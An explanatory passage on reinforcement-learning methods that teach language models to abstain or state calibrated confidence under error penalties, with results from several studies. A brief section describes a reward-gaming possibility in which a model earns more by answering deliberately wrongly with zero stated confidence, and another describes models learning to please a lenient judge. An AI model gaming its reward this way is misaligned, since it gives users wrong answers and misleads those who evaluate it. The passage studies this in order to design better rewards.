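The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Before training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 lowered the model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%, when it should have raised it. After training at a penalty of 5, the model answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. After training at a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of the questions.

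This looks like the collapse on the logic puzzles, but here no other model in the experiment does better. At a penalty of 10, the model trained at a penalty of 5 would lose about 0.03 points per question, because 87% is below the threshold of 91%. A better-informed model might find more questions worth answering, but for this one, abstaining almost every time may be close to the best hedge.

The learned caution carried over to MedQA, which uses long patient descriptions rather than short questions like MedMCQA's. The model trained with a penalty of 5 answered 5.6% of the MedQA questions and got 85.7% of those right.

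### Reading the penalty from the prompt

Each of these models has one level of caution, so a user would have to switch models when errors start to matter more. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single model on MATH, with each prompt stating a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

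A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. The reason may be that ignoring the prompt is already a reasonable policy. A model that ignores the stated penalty has an average reward of

P(right) − 3.6 × P(wrong),

which is the reward for training at a fixed penalty of 3.6. The model can therefore settle on a threshold of 78% for every problem without learning to use the number in the prompt.

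The experiment suggests that a model learns a fixed level of caution much more easily than it learns to adjust it, even when training rewards the adjustment. Hedging against a stated penalty requires this adjustment, and training without stated penalties encourages it even less.

Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning is a related attempt to train one model for many levels of risk. In the version that Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025) tested, the user states a target accuracy t, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), which makes t the confidence threshold. The trained model made errors at about the same rate whatever the target. Wu's team attributed this to noise from training on many targets at once.

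*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause. The training algorithm, GRPO, takes the reward for each response to a problem, subtracts the average reward for that problem, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If six responses are abstentions and two are wrong answers, each wrong answer gets a value of −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only when the responses include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such mixtures were rare.

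He and colleagues removed the division, so in this example a wrong answer has a value of −0.75 at a penalty of 1 and −6.75 at a penalty of 9. Large penalties could now dominate training, so they also multiplied all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. For a target of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. This scaling doesn't change which option has the higher expected reward, because it multiplies both rewards by the same positive number.

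The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems and reading questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model no longer responded to the target. Each setting had only one training run, but this is good evidence that the division caused the failure in their experiment.

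The model was still too willing to answer at high targets, reaching only 81% when the target was 90%. It did worst on obscure facts. When it had to answer every question in SimpleQA-Verified, it got fewer than 5% right, and when it could abstain, its average score across the targets was still below zero. On AIME problems, it generally met the target, even when the researchers varied the target in steps of one percentage point and raised it to 95%, beyond the range used in training.

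The division can't explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues found, because their training algorithm already left it out. They trained for up to 150 steps, while He and colleagues trained for nearly 600 and saw the model begin to treat the 90% target differently only around halfway through. He and colleagues also stated the confidence threshold in their prompts, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues stated points, from which their model had to work out the threshold. The newer result shows that one model can learn to follow a stated threshold, but not that it could derive that threshold from a penalty.

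### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also train a model to report its chance of being right and leave the decision to someone else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

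p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. When q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

A scoring rule that makes honesty optimal is called proper, but not every proper rule works here. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. The model would therefore gain by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds the one point given for a right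 answer. The danger may be smaller in practice, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues found no concrete evidence of such gaming in their experiments.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a reading test, after removing some of the evidence needed to answer the questions. They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with an RLVR model whose confidence came from a second network trained to predict whether its answers were right. The table also gives averages for six tests that none of the models had trained on.

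| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly matched RLVR's accuracy on HotpotQA and was much better calibrated. Its calibration error on the other tests was still large, so a user who applied a strict confidence threshold there could accept many wrong answers.

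He and colleagues show how this reward relates to penalties. Suppose a user accepts an answer whenever q is at least t, gaining 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. Adding up these payoffs over all thresholds and doubling the total gives

2∫₀^q (y − t) dt = 2qy − q² = y − (q − y)².

RLCR therefore trains a model for every penalty at once, as long as something outside the model compares the model's confidence with the threshold. The Behavioral Alignment Score also averages over thresholds, but its losses grow without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. In RLCR no single loss exceeds 1, so a confident error can't dominate the total.

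### Applying the threshold outside the model

Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR-style model on MATH and applied the optimal threshold to its stated confidence. They compared this model with the Reinforced Hesitation model trained at each penalty. The last column gives the difference in score per 100 problems.

| Penalty | RLCR, right | RLCR, wrong | Reinforced Hesitation, right | Reinforced Hesitation, wrong | Advantage of Reinforced Hesitation |
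|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 18.6 |

The large gap at a penalty of 10 comes partly from the confidence values that the RLCR model outputs. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 discarded nearly half of its right answers. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model output confidence only in tenths. If this model did the same, a threshold of 0.91 would reject every answer given with 90% confidence. About 92% of the newly rejected answers were right, so they were worth giving even at this penalty. Keeping them would have closed about a third of the gap.

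More training may not remove such gaps in the confidence scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns only from confidence values it already produces. A model that never states 93% confidence therefore can't learn when that value would be appropriate.

He and colleagues found a smaller difference between RLCR with an outside threshold and direct training on targets. On their 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods made about as many errors when they answered the same share of questions. Direct training let the model abstain more at high targets, but did not make it clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the benchmarks and targets, direct training scored higher on the larger model (0.188 against 0.146), and RLCR scored higher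 on the smaller one (0.173 against 0.153).

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and train a second network to score its answers. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems, a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one 78% of the time with this method and 67% of the time with plain RLCR. Extra fine-tuning brought RLCR up to 78%, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. But after training on HotpotQA, the second network ranked a right answer above a wrong one 58% of the time on unfamiliar tests, compared with 68% for RLCR. The method also requires running two large models.

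A threshold applied outside the model lets the developer change the penalty without retraining, but it can only accept or reject what the model has written. As in RiskEval, its usefulness also depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is.

### Tasks without an answer key

Penalty training depends on a checker that can recognise a right answer. Even on MATH, 10% to 21% of the answers marked wrong, depending on the model, differed from the reference only in notation. These checking errors matter more as the penalty grows. If a model is always right but the checker rejects 10% of its answers, then at a penalty of 10 the expected reward for answering is 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1. Training would then teach the model to abstain on questions it can answer perfectly.

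Essays, advice and summaries have no answer key, so a reward model or another language model has to judge them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes one such method, in which a model states its confidence in each sentence and a judge checks whether the sentence is factually correct. The model then learns to predict how likely the judge is to accept a claim, which may differ from how likely the claim is to be true.

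For example, suppose the judge accepts every true claim and 30% of false ones. A claim with a 60% chance of being true has a 72% chance of being accepted. At a penalty of 2, the threshold is 67%, so the model would learn to make the claim when it should leave it out. Pessimistic rewards could help if several judges disagreed about the claim, but not if they all made the same mistake.

Errors in open-ended answers also differ in how much harm they do. Reinforced Hesitation deducts the same penalty, λ, for every wrong answer, which suits a maths test. In medical advice, a wrong dose and a misspelt drug name would need different penalties, and someone would have to set them. A model may also be able to leave out one doubtful sentence and keep the rest, so the choice between answering and abstaining is too coarse. Mohamadi and colleagues list tasks whose answers can't be checked exactly as future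 work.

These experiments also don't show whether the caution would persist after preference training. Damani et al. and He et al. both started from base models, and neither applied RLHF after the penalty training. If raters preferred a confident answer over "I don't know", RLHF could reward the guessing that the penalties had discouraged.
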